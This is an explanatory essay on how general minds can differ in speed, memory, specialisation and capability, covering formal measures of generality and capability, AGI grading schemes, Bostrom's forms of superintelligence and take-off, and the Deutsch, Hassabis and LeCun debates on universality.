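# How generally intelligent minds can differ in capability, and what this means for AI take-off

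## What a general mind is and how two of them can differ

A general mind can learn to do many unrelated kinds of things, such as cooking a meal, reading a contract, finding its way across an unfamiliar town and proving a theorem. Human beings are the usual example. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long hoped to build machines of similar breadth, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two minds can be equally general without being even roughly equal in ability.

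Two computers can run the same learning program and still differ greatly in capability. Suppose one has a thousand times the speed and memory of the other, and both start with the same textbooks and the same problem. In a hundred hours, the faster machine does computation that would take the slower one more than eleven years. Given those eleven years, the slower machine would reach the same results, at least on problems that fit into its memory. If a problem requires storing fifty books' worth of intermediate results and the slower machine has room for only one, it needs more storage, and extra time alone won't help. The two machines can therefore learn the same things if time and memory are unlimited, but within a hundred hours and with the memory it has, the slower one can learn far less.

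### Three senses of "equally general"

People who call two minds equally general may mean that both use the same learning algorithm. A general learning algorithm can acquire skills in many unrelated domains without anyone redesigning it for each. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives an example from board games. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered Go, carried over much better. A variant broke the previous records in chess, and the same algorithm also excelled at Atari video games. The algorithm is general, but a network trained only on Go cannot play chess until it trains on chess, so two systems can use the same algorithm and have no skills in common.

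Someone else may mean that both minds could learn the same things given unlimited time and memory. This is universality, the ability to learn or compute anything computable under those conditions. In Naval's *Deutsch Files II*, the physicist David Deutsch traces the idea to Alan Turing and states it as the principle that a computer can perform the computations that any other computer can. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he applied it to minds, saying that AGI and humans "have the same range". Universality ignores how much time and memory a task takes. For example, a person with pencil and paper can carry out every step of a program that forecasts tomorrow's weather, but would take far too long to finish the forecast by then.

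The remaining sense of generality concerns results. Strictly speaking, generality is how evenly a mind succeeds across kinds of task, up to the difficulty it can handle. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a mind completes with the resources it has. An eight-year-old who reads, adds, draws and tells stories at an eight-year-old's level is as general as an adult who does all four at an adult's level, but the adult is more capable. A chess engine has great capability on one kind of task and none on the rest. Researchers have a formal measure that scores generality and capability separately. Generality also comes in degrees, as *If Anyone Builds It* stresses, though some well-known schemes have only the labels "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to that two-way split and proposed five levels, which rise with the breadth of tasks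 an AI agent has mastered. Such breadth is close to evenness but not quite the same, since a mind might master many tasks and still be far better at some than at others.

These senses are easily confused. In 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that humans only seem general, and that they are bad at chess, for instance, because they lack the speed and memory to search the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, and that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis uses "general" for what is defined above as universality, and "universal intelligence" for the much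 stronger ability to act intelligently in every computable environment.

Hassabis and LeCun hardly disagree about chess itself. Hassabis granted that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, has finite memory and limited time for each move, which is most of LeCun's point. LeCun took the argument further in a paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that a brain amounts to a universal computer, but argue that even if it does, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People fail to notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots. That seems right, although nobody would ever want to solve most possible problems. Whichever side is right, what a mind could learn eventually still differs from what it can do with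 the resources it has. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure intelligence by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, and two minds that could eventually learn exactly the same things can differ enormously in that speed.

Psychologists add another meaning. When many people take many different tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. The general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of that variation in scores, so it describes how people differ from one another. *General intelligence*, an essay on GreaterWrong, objects that this doesn't address what AI researchers want to know, which is what separates humans from chimpanzees. It compares the general factor to a "Fly-Q" that would predict which pigeons fly faster than others, and argues that someone trying to build the first aeroplane would do better to ask how birds stay up at all. The objection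 is fair when the goal is to build a general mind, but comparing minds that already exist requires studying how they vary.

### How a language model works

Much of the evidence about machines comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a very large network of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the network does with its input. The weights start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, many facts and considerable skill. Developers usually then train the model further, rewarding answers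 that people prefer or solutions that pass a program's checks.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. In use, the model works from its weights and from the text in its context window, which is limited to what it can take in at once. This text includes its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. The weights are stored as a file, and a company that wants ten thousand copies of the model loads the same file onto many machines, so every copy starts with the same knowledge and habits. The copies diverge only because they receive different text and because most systems pick each token partly by chance.

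### The ways in which minds differ

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single scale for ranking minds is arbitrary, because if one formula gives a system an overall intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible gives it a very different score. An ability profile, which lists a mind's scores by domain without summing them into one number, is more useful. But a profile records only results, and several properties that affect those results can vary while the learning algorithm stays the same.

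Speed is how much thinking a mind does per hour of outside time. Two people may read the same report with the same understanding, one in twenty minutes and the other in an hour. A language model produces the same kind of text on faster chips, but sooner. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his estimate that digital minds could have components ten million times faster than neurons. Such a mind wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a brain, because a program may need many more steps to reach the same thought.

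Thinking time is how much computation a mind uses on one problem before it answers. The same chess player makes better moves with an hour on the clock than with three minutes. Many current language models can write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they reply, and developers or users can often limit the length of these chains. Thinking time is easy to confune with speed, because a mind that thinks for longer and a mind that thinks more slowly both take longer to answer. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) noted that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of that year, often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. The model may have been doing more computation at the same speed.

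Working memory is the information a mind can hold and manipulate at once. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with tasks such as appending 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reversing the result. Most adults can do this in their heads. Most would fail with a list of fifteen numbers, but someone with an unusually large working memory might succeed. The rough equivalent for a language model is its context window. A window of 8,000 tokens holds a long essay, and one of a million tokens holds several novels. A model with a larger window doesn't necessarily make good use of what is in it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that very long contexts are expensive to process and can overload the model's attention mechanism.

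Long-term memory is what a mind stores from experience and can use later. A person with severe amnesia may follow a conversation well and have no memory of it the next day, so people can lose the ability to form long-term memories while keeping the memory they need in the moment. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar split in the models they tested. Their scheme gives ten abilities equal weight, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, even though both had absorbed a huge stock of facts in training. Those models date from 2023 and 2025, and their scores should not be assumed to hold for later ones. The usual remedies are to put past material back into the context window or to let the model search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues regard both as workarounds, and suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the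 model's weights in response to new experience.

Specialisation is greater ability in some domains than in others. It can be built in, as human vision is, or it can come from training or learning. In an example from If Anyone Builds It, Alice has just moved to a new town and memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth is better at driving everywhere else. Deep Blue's specialisation came from its designers, while two developers who start with the same language model can specialise it differently by training it further, one on legal documents and the other on computer code. Goldfeder and colleagues think some specialisation is unavoidable in any finite mind, because effort put into one set of tasks is not available for others. How large this trade-off is in practice is a separate question. Skills also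 overlap, so what Beth learned from the map would help her design a street layout for another town.

Values are what a mind prefers or pursues, as distinct from how well it pursues it. Two equally skilled chemists may choose different work, one on vaccines and the other on nerve gas. Developers can also train two versions of a model from the same weights so that one refuses to write a fraudulent email and the other writes it, though both write about equally well. According to The Decoder, LeCun, who rejects most of Hassabis's case, also holds that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things.

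Minds can also differ in how many copies of them exist, though this applies almost only to software. A doctor's identical twin still has to go to medical school to become a doctor, but once a model has learned to read X-rays, its owner can run a copy on every machine available. A group of copies can do more at once if the work divides into parts and the copies can pass results to each other efficiently, but no single copy becomes cleverer. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, because they share the same weights.

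### Superintelligence and take-off

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind or system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence 5* describes the three forms he thinks it could take. A speed superintelligence could do what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. It need not be faster or better at what humans already do.

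The speed and collective forms correspond fairly directly to two of the differences above, speed and the number of copies, but the two forms are not interchangeable. In the same summary's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone working at ten times the normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. Quality is the hardest form to define, since nobody knows how to multiply it by ten, and working memory, long-term memory and specialisation might all contribute to it. Bostrom expects that any of the forms could eventually produce the others, so they would differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually achieve.

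Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Here, it is rapid if it takes days to months and slow if it takes many years. Bostrom draws the boundaries differently, which invites misunderstanding. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, his next chapter defines a fast take-off as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-month take-off is therefore rapid here but moderate under his definition. *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates the moderate case with AI systems that are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein by 2066.

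The first question is whether general learning algorithms produce minds that differ in speed, thinking time, memory, specialisation and values, or whether such minds converge as they learn. The second is whether any differences affect how fast superintelligence could arrive. A yes to one doesn't settle the other. For example, a million copies of a human-level system, each running a hundred times faster than a person, could finish far more in a week than a person could. But they might spend most of that week waiting on a bottleneck, the part of a process that limits the whole when the other parts speed up, such as an experiment that takes a month however quickly anyone thinks about it.

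## Measuring generality separately from capability

Most people would call a pocket calculator general at multiplication, even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would be narrow, however long its display. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses these examples to explain why generality makes sense only up to some level of difficulty. A machine is narrow if it fails on easy problems of one kind while solving harder ones of another. Failing on very hard problems doesn't make it narrow, because no finite machine can solve every problem.

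In *I.G.* (2018), Hernández-Orallo turned this idea into a measure that gives each mind one number for capability and another for generality. In 2021 he and four colleagues refined the measure and applied it to people, other animals and computer programs.

### How the measure works

The measure uses a set of tasks, each with a difficulty h of zero or more. For each value of h, the tester calculates ψ(h), the share of tasks at that difficulty that the mind solves. Plotted against h, ψ(h) usually starts high and falls as the tasks get harder.

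Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A mind that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond it has a capability of 4. This can differ from an average test score, because each level of difficulty counts equally, however many questions the test has at that level.

Generality takes another step. The curve's first moment, M, adds up the successes again, but weights each by its difficulty:

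M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the tasks the mind solves. For the mind that stops dead at 4, this average is 2, exactly half its capability. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes further to the right, so its average is higher. Spread, S, measures that excess, and generality is one divided by spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality = 1/S

If a mind solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If its success declines gradually as tasks get harder, its spread is roughly the width of the range of difficulty over which the decline happens.

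Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10, and four minds take the test.

| Mind | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| B | All up to difficulty 8 | 8 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| C | 40% at every level | 4 | 4.9 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D | Only those above difficulty 6 | 4 | 6.9 | 0.14 | −1 |

For C, M is 20, so 2M − Ψ² is 40 − 16 = 24, whose square root is about 4.9. A and B are equally general, although B has twice A's capability. A and C have the same capability and would get the same mark on a test with equal numbers of questions at every level, but C fails 60% of the easiest tasks. The last column comes from the 2021 version, which rescales generality because the raw figure can be infinite and depends on the units of difficulty. On this scale, a perfectly general mind gets 1, a mind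 with the same success rate at every level gets 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1.

B solves everything that A solves. Similarly, when any two perfectly general minds differ in capability, the weaker one has no speciality in which it beats the stronger. Real minds are more uneven. Suppose half the tasks are verbal and half mathematical, and a fifth mind can handle verbal tasks up to difficulty 4 and mathematical ones up to 8. It solves all tasks up to 4 and half of those from 4 to 8, which gives it a capability of 6 and a spread of 2. A mind with the two limits swapped gets the same numbers. The measure therefore detects unevenness between subjects without needing a list of them, which is useful because people disagree about how to divide subjects. Finding out which subject a mind is good at still requires an ability profile.

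C's flat curve is also ambiguous, because C might always solve the same 40% of tasks or might solve any given task on 40% of its attempts. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 version removes the ambiguity by counting a task as solved only if the mind's expected success on it passes a threshold, such as 70%. The 2021 version uses average success directly, so an unreliable mind and a specialised one can get the same spread.

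### What the tests found

In the first of the 2021 tests, 496 people each tried 23 mazes. Each maze was a lattice with yellow dots, and the solver had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. Across participants, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03, so a person's overall performance gave practically no information about whether their failures fell on the harder mazes. Average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of participants scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. The team thought some of them might have used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. But with only 23 mazes each, a few careless slips would have the same effect, and such random error tends to push any correlation towards zero. The 0.03 is therefore good evidence that the two scores can vary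 independently in practice, but weaker evidence that the underlying traits are unrelated.

The second test used letter series, in which the solver continues a sequence such as a, c, e, g or fills in a gap. It had 35 problems and 48 human participants. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.36, so the more capable people tended to be somewhat more general. The team also scored 12 computer programs on the same problems. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet are the study's clearest case of high capability without matching generality. Both reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series built on regular steps but failed simple series built on other patterns.

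The object-recognition analysis reused results from an earlier experiment on 1,472 people, five macaques and six image-recognition networks. Each participant saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. Across the eight groups, capability and normalised generality correlated at 0.92, and humans came first on both. The paper cautions that the experiment's design alone might have caused this correlation. The range of difficulties was small, so the more capable groups had little room to fail unevenly, and each result was an average over many trials. Eight groups are also very few for a correlation.

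The last test measured odour memory in 10 rats. On each trial a rat had to tell a new scent from one it had met before, and difficulty was the number of scents it had to remember, up to about 70. Researchers often score this task by counting correct choices before the first error, which assumes that a rat remembers reliably up to some limit and then fails. For most of the rats, accuracy hardly changed as the number of scents grew, so their generality was low. The rats may have been erratic, but the team also took seriously the possibility that the number of scents isn't what makes a trial hard. A low generality score can therefore come from a poor measure of difficulty as well as from narrow abilities.

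None of these four tests suggests that minds become narrower as they become more capable. But each test used only one kind of task. Someone who performs evenly across mazes may still be far better at mazes than at cooking or contract law, which these tests would not show. Measuring breadth across such unrelated activities would require putting them all on one scale of difficulty.

### Who decides what is difficult

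The main objection to the measure is that both scores depend on who defines difficulty. Hernández-Orallo concedes that changing the spacing between tasks changes the area under the curve, even if the tasks stay in the same order. In the example above, suppose someone replaces each difficulty h with h²/10. The scale still runs from 0 to 10, and the tasks stay in the same order. But A's capability drops from 4 to 1.6 and B's from 8 to 6.4, while C, which solves 40% of tasks at every difficulty, stays at 4. C used to have the same capability as A and now has two and a half times as much. A and B remain perfectly general, and B is still more capable than A.

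Changing the order of the tasks by difficulty is a bigger problem for measuring generality. Most people find it hard to multiply twelve-digit numbers and easy to recognise a cup, and for decades the reverse was true of computers. An early computer therefore looks very narrow if difficulty is the share of people who fail a task, and a person looks just as narrow if it is the share of early computers that fail. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate difficulty from the results of the AI systems they were comparing, and acknowledged that the scores may change when the set of systems changes.

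The 2021 team derives difficulty from the task itself wherever possible, using features such as the number of elements in a puzzle, the amount of distortion in a picture, or the memory and computation that a solution requires. A mind's scores then stay the same whoever else takes the test. By contrast, with the methods psychologists use to find the general factor, adding many copies of one odd program to the sample could change the results for everyone else. The team also recommends including tasks so easy that every mind solves them and others so hard that every mind fails. For the letter series, difficulty was based on the length and running time of a computer program that could produce the sequence, and this measure predicted fairly well which series people found hard.

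That deals with the influence of other test-takers, but people still have to choose among several reasonable definitions of difficulty. This choice changed which programs ranked as most capable and most general when the team compared 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species from measurements of their petals and sepals. Under one definition, a flower is difficult if many of its ten nearest neighbours in the data belong to other species. The most capable program was then a neural network, and the most general was a type of decision tree. Under another, difficulty is the number of conditions a decision tree checks before it assigns the flower to a species. With that definition, a linear discriminant was the most capable and a support vector machine was the most general. The more capable programs were noticeably less general only under the first definition.

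So it seems wise to compute the scores under several definitions of difficulty and rely on the results that hold under all of them. The team thought a universal measure of difficulty might even be possible. Without one, anyone who claims that two minds are equally general across mathematics, cooking and conversation has to judge how hard tasks in one field are compared with tasks in the others.

### Measures that give one number

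Older proposals avoid some of these choices by giving each mind a single score. The best known comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a definition that would cover people, animals and machines alike. They imagine an agent placed in every environment that a computer could simulate, where it acts and receives rewards. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does:

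Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

The formula rewards breadth, since an agent has to do well in many environments to get a high total, but it can't separate breadth from skill. Across four equally complex environments, an agent that earns half the possible reward in each adds as much to its total as one that earns all of it in two and none in the others. Likewise, an agent whose total goes up may have become better at what it already did or learned something new. No choice of weights would fix this, because different sets of scores could still add up to the same total.

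The weights also have problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. No program can compute K(μ) for every environment, so nobody can compute the score exactly. AIXI, the theoretical agent from which the measure derives, can't be computed exactly either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AIXI as a mathematical ideal that serves mainly as a benchmark for theory.

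In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different single score, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, the score for each task is how far the system had to generalise beyond what it had seen, divided by the built-in knowledge and experience it needed. Intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks. If two students reach the same standard in Italian, one after a hundred hours and the other after a thousand, the first has learned more efficiently, unless she already spoke Spanish. This measure is closer to a learning rate than to capability as defined here, because a fast learner who has only just started may still be able to do very little.

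The average hides unevenness, as Legg and Hutter's sum does. A system that learns half the tasks very efficiently and the rest hardly at all can have the same average as one that learns all of them moderately efficiently. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term memories, but its overall score of 57% doesn't show this.

### Generality as a target for evaluation

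Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that people who evaluate language models should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. As part of their case, they compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work, with the same models' rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles were not necessarily better liked. Rankings also did not carry over reliably between answering questions, extracting names from text and solving programming problems. These results count against using puzzles to choose a model for everyday work. They are weaker evidence against measuring intelligence, because votes may reward a pleasant style and the puzzles may be a poor test of intelligence.

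The philosophical part of the case separates three assumptions. Generality is the aim that a system should do well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent everything that matters, and realism is the belief that a real inner property called intelligence explains a system's successes. Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for all three sports. Another treats handball and badminton as the tasks that count, and the robot fails at polo. A third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single set of traits suits all three sports. Since the first engineer succeeds without assuming stability or realism, Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluation doesn't need either assumption. The example shows that the assumptions are separable, but not that realism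 is false, because they stipulate that the third engineer fails.

Dhar and colleagues' strongest point is about averages. If two systems have the same average score but one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, no sensible buyer would treat them as equivalent. An evaluation therefore has to use the shape of the success curve as well as its average height. This is a good reason to report generality, and it is why A and C need different scores. But Dhar and colleagues begin by defining generality as average performance across tasks, which is the kind of figure they later criticise.

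They then switch to measuring generality as one divided by spread, but they define spread differently from the 2021 formula. Theirs is how far the solved tasks lie from their own average difficulty, so it grows whenever a mind becomes able to solve harder tasks. By their formula, A has a spread of about 2.3, B about 6.5 and C about 5.8. B, which solves every task up to difficulty 8, comes out less general than C, which fails six in ten of the easiest. The 2021 formula avoids this because it subtracts the spread that greater capability produces by itself.

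Dhar and colleagues also show that averaging over n independent tasks makes the estimate of a system's overall performance more precise by a factor of about √n. This is a good reason to test on many tasks, but it applies equally to measuring intelligence. Their proposal also requires evaluators to choose a representative mix of tasks, which turns the dispute over who defines difficulty into one over who picks the tasks. And generality can't be the only target, because A and B would then get the same result.

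### Grading performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, avoids the need for a difficulty scale by comparing AI systems with people. It places systems on a grid of performance and breadth, where breadth is either narrow or general. On performance, an "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate adults.

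The grid rates performance and generality separately, whereas a single score would merge them. In the January 2024 version, AlphaGo is virtuoso but narrow, and ChatGPT is general but only emerging. Morris and colleagues also list the best language models of the time as competent narrow systems, for tasks such as short essays and simple code. So the same model can be general by the standard of an unskilled person and narrow by the standard of a skilled one. This is because they define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, and raising that level usually shrinks the range.

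Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide breadth more finely, into five levels. The first is mastery of a single task, such as AlphaGo's mastery of Go. The second is mastery of a group of closely related tasks, such as board games, and the third is mastery of several different domains, where they put ChatGPT-3.5. The fourth covers most human cognitive domains, and the fifth covers all of them. But they have no separate scale for how well a system performs. Their other three scales measure autonomy, the complexity of a system's goals, and efficacy, by which they mean how much a system can affect its surroundings. Every level of breadth also requires "mastery", which implies some standard of performance, but they don't specify that standard.

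Human percentiles have drawbacks too. They make a system's grade depend on how well people do, the kind of dependence the 2021 team wanted to remove. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Morris and colleagues don't specify precisely enough how percentiles correspond to levels, and the choice of tests and any later revision remain tied to the company that wrote the scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind grid, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a list of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

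The two schemes would fit together fairly easily in a grid, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of breadth as the columns and Morris and colleagues' levels of performance as the rows. A novice who can do a little of everything and an expert who does it all well would be in the same column, several rows apart.

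## Whether all general minds can learn the same things

A novice who can do a little of everything may become an expert in some of it after years of practice. It is harder to say whether she could master all of it, or whether some other general mind could understand things she never could. David Deutsch thinks that no mind could understand things that people can't, and that other minds can have an advantage over people only in speed, memory and what they have learned so far.

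### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch gave the argument in a podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, in two parts, one about hardware and one about explanation. With the support he gives elsewhere, it has six steps.

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, provided, as Quanta Magazine (2015) notes, that it has enough memory and time.
2. A universal computer can imitate anything a physical object does, in as much detail as anyone likes. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch infers that AGI must be possible, since a brain is a physical object.
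3. A brain is itself a universal computer. People's hardware limits therefore "boil down to speed and memory capacity".
4. Technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
5. People can create any explanation that any other mind can create.
6. People and AGIs therefore have the same range, and differ only in speed, memory and what they have learned.

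He also uses the second step to answer people who think that love or mathematical insight needs a special part of the brain, which other minds might lack. Such a part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals could replace it, so someone born without that part could get the ability from an implant.

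For the fifth step, Deutsch relies on an argument from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If brains lack something that no machine could supply, he argues, part of the world is inexplicable, and he considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural.

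Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute this step. He asks his opponents to explain why some idea would be impossible to understand, and he thinks they have no explanation. Mathematicians can explain why undecidable propositions can be neither proved nor disproved. But Deutsch says that even if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, people could still write the function down and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, but they would still understand the law.

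Deutsch's argument is compatible with very large practical limits. He accepts that many travelling salesman problems, which involve finding the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also accepts that people with the same range can know and do very different things. The podcaster Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch thinks Hall's brain is capable of learning it, but that he never will because he doesn't want it enough to go through the process.

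Deutsch (2019) gives a much larger example from prehistory in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that people's ancestors could already think creatively hundreds of thousands of years ago, yet in a typical generation nobody invented anything, because their cultures suppressed any departure from tradition. If he is right, minds with the same range can differ in achievement as much as people who build campfires and people who build power stations.

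Deutsch still thinks the range of ideas a mind can have matters, because a mind that can't have certain ideas will eventually need one of them. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch imagines people in 1900 who want to know how to produce enough electricity for the year 2000. None of them would have said the answer was in the uranium atom, and a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. This is a good reason not to restrict a mind's ideas in advance, but it doesn't show that human minds are free of such restrictions.

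### Running a mind and being that mind

The first three steps are fairly secure, at least for a brain with an unlimited supply of paper, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. A universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, but a person has to come up with an explanation herself, and she may not find it even if she has enough memory to hold it.

Deutsch's own remarks about apes show the gap between what a brain could run and what its current mind could learn. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone altered the brain neuron by neuron, even though it has far less memory than a human's. He said the result would be a person inside deficient hardware. That person could presumably study quantum theory, but the ape would not have learned anything, because its mind would be gone. Similarly, a human brain with enough extra memory might run the mind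 of a far more capable alien, but it wouldn't follow that the original human could have learned what the alien knows.

What a mind can learn therefore depends on its program as well as its hardware, and two programs may differ in range even if both run on universal machines. Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that the human program has the widest possible range. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he says that there could conceivably be several levels of universality, but that he knows of no plausible argument for them. He tentatively assumes there is only one, which minds reach in a single jump.

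Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, a mind that is better than human minds and not just faster, depends on the same gap. In *Superintelligence* he points to people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise or hum a simple tune but are normal in most other ways. If a small difference in wiring can remove one ability and leave the rest, then wiring that no human has might add an ability, without more computing power than a brain has. Deutsch could reply that an implant would give the missing ability to anyone who wanted it. But until that implant exists, a mind that already had the extra wiring could do things that people can't. Bostrom and Deutsch disagree much more about what people could eventually become than about what they can do with the brains they were born with.

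One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book argues that a limit on the quantity of memory is also a limit on quality, because it restricts the concepts and theories a mind can entertain. Another replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Which of them is right depends on how much time the mind has. A student who must follow a proof this afternoon has to manage with the memory she has, while a civilisation with a century can build more.

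### Where Hassabis and LeCun disagree

Demis Hassabis used much the same idea of universality against Yann LeCun in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he wrote that human brains and AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, "are approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. LeCun had complained that people are bad at chess, but Hassabis thought it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

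LeCun's position resembles Rees's. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems they cannot imagine. In a later paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues separate two claims that people make when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, and the other is that a person can specialise in any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They think both are circular, because both define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

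Their main evidence against the second claim is that it is no longer hard to write a program that beats Magnus Carlsen. They conclude that he is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

But the chess example is better evidence of limited speed and memory than of limited range. Suppose a program examines a million positions a second and thinks for one minute. A person following the same instructions with pencil and paper, at ten seconds a position, would choose the same move after about nineteen years. Hassabis would count that as being able to learn what the program does, while LeCun would say that a player who needs nineteen years for a move can't play chess, so their disagreement is about what "general" means.

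Goldfeder and colleagues also disagree with Hassabis about what to build less than their language suggests. They propose to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't. After some training, such a system would also fit the description of AGI they quote from Hassabis, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can.

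Some of the disagreement is about facts. For example, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a brain is an approximate Turing machine. A patient person with unlimited paper can carry out the steps of a Turing machine, since Turing modelled it on a human clerk. But Hassabis's argument requires that the same person could learn every skill from experience, which this doesn't show.

A second factual question is whether one system can match specialists at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will do neither as well as a specialist. They point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's very successful program for predicting protein structures, and to experiments in which training a network on one task made it worse at another. They acknowledge that learning one task can help with another when the two share a common structure. They also describe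 models that send each input to a specialised part of the same network. If such a model matched the specialists, people could reasonably call it either one general system or a team of narrow ones. Their evidence shows that specialising often improves performance, but not how much a system with far more computing power would lose by being broad.

Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker had a friendlier version of this argument in Walker's dialogue. Deutsch said that fifty years ago washing machines had custom electronics that could do nothing else, but manufacturers now find it cheaper to install a universal computer and program it. Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on that chip. Deutsch agreed that graphics hardware would probably always be specialised, but thought it might be convenient to keep the underlying computation general.

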